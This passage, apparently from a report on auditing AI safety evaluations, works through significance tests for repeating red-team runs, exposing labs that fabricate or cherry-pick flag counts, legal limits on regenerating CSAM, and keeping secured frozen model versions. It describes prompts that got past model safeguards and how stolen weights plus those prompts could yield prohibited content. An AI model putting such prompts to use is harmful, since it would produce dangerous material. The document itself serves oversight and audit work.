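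z = (0.024 − 0.020) / √(p(1 − p) × 2 / 10,000)

If the repeat produces 240 flags, the two runs together have 440 flags in 20,000 outputs, so the pooled flag rate p is 0.022 and z is 1.93. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if z is above 1.96, so 240 flags are just about compatible with the original result. With 250 flags in the repeat, p is 0.0225 and z is 2.38, which is significant.

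| Flags in the second run | Rate | z | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 2.2% | 0.99 | No |
| 240 | 2.4% | 1.93 | No |
| 250 | 2.5% | 2.38 | Yes |

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the rates are equal. With 240 flags, the true rate in the second run could be anywhere from about the same as in the first to 0.8 percentage points higher. The auditor should report that range.

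This test assumes that the two runs are independent, as they would be if the auditor wrote new prompts of the same kind. If the auditor uses the same prompts, the runs will usually be more alike than the test expects, because some prompts nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. The test can then miss a real change. Comparing the labels prompt by prompt solves this. Suppose that 180 prompts led to a flag both times, 20 only in the first run and 60 only in the second. The totals are still 200 and 240, but the relevant calculation now uses only the prompts whose labels changed:

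z = (60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) = 4.5

That is strong evidence that something changed between the runs. The auditor needs only the two sets of labels to make this comparison, so the laboratory can delete the outputs beforehand.

Repeating the test would expose a laboratory that had made up labels to halve its reported rate, because the repeat would produce about 200 flags where the laboratory had reported 100 (z = 5.8). A laboratory that had run an honest test three times and published the lowest result would not be exposed, because choosing the lowest would reduce the count by only about 12 flags on average, which is well within chance variation.

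### When a repeat is illegal or dangerous

Repeating the test in full would produce about 200 more flagged outputs. At the error rates assumed earlier, the run would contain about 112 truly prohibited outputs. Making CSAM images again may be a new offence, even if the audit has a good reason. An American laboratory therefore cannot use this method for CSAM.

In the United Kingdom, an authorised site could repeat the test. The laboratory would send its model and prompts to the site, the authorised testers would run the prompts again, and only the labels and totals would leave. This might suit an authorisation that required testers to delete every image within hours, because nobody would have to keep the images between the two runs. But the authorisation would have to allow a second run.

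When the outputs are lawful but hazardous, such as weapons instructions, the laboratory can reduce the danger by repeating only a random part of the test. If its system gives identical text each time, the auditor can draw the same 350 rows as in the earlier sampling plan. The laboratory regenerates their outputs, the auditor checks the hashes and grades the outputs, and the laboratory deletes them again. About 26 of the 350 would actually be prohibited. The laboratory must keep the salts for the hash check, but it no longer has to store any outputs while it waits for the auditor.

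If the text varies, the auditor can repeat 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and compare the rates. This should produce about 20 flags and 11 truly prohibited outputs. The smaller run produces less prohibited content, but it also makes differences harder to detect. A difference from the original 2% would be significant only if the smaller run gave at least 30 flags, a rate of 3%.

### Keeping a frozen version of the model

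Repeating a test is a fair check only if the model is the same. Companies update and eventually withdraw the models they host, and faults can go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. They also checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two were close to the configuration they advertised, while the other three differed more from the reference version. Two of those three used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference.

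Safeguards also change for good reasons, because a company that learns from a test which prompts work ought to block them. If it blocked 150 of the 200 successful prompts, repeating the test would produce about 50 flags, and the original result would look badly wrong even though it was reported honestly.

The remedy is a frozen version, a complete copy of the system as it was on the day of the test. It includes:

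- the model's weights, with a published hash;
- the hidden instructions, the conversation template and every filter that was switched on;
- the server software, the number format and the type and number of processors;
- the grader and its instructions.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. But only the company can freeze a commercial model, so an outside tester has to get a written promise that the version will remain available until the audit is over. The auditor can then test the frozen version to check the published rate, and the current version to see whether the model has improved.

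A frozen copy of the model may be more dangerous than the outputs it replaces. A thief with the weights and the 200 prompts that worked could generate as many new texts as they liked from a model without the latest safeguards, whereas stealing the flagged outputs would yield only 200 texts, many of them harmless. For image models, the new British offence of possessing a generator designed to produce CSAM could also cover the frozen copy.

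The danger the frozen version adds depends on who already has the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so another copy makes no difference, and the laboratory should concentrate on protecting the prompts. A company normally keeps its own weights under tight security and can store the frozen version with them. If the auditor holds the only key to the encrypted prompts, a thief would have to break into two organisations to get both. Sealed hardware could repeat the test without revealing the weights to the auditor or the prompts to the company.

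The frozen version also needs an end date. If the laboratory has promised to support an audit for two years, it should destroy the prompts and any spare copies of the weights when that period ends. After that, nobody can regenerate the outputs, and an auditor has only the run record and the hashes.
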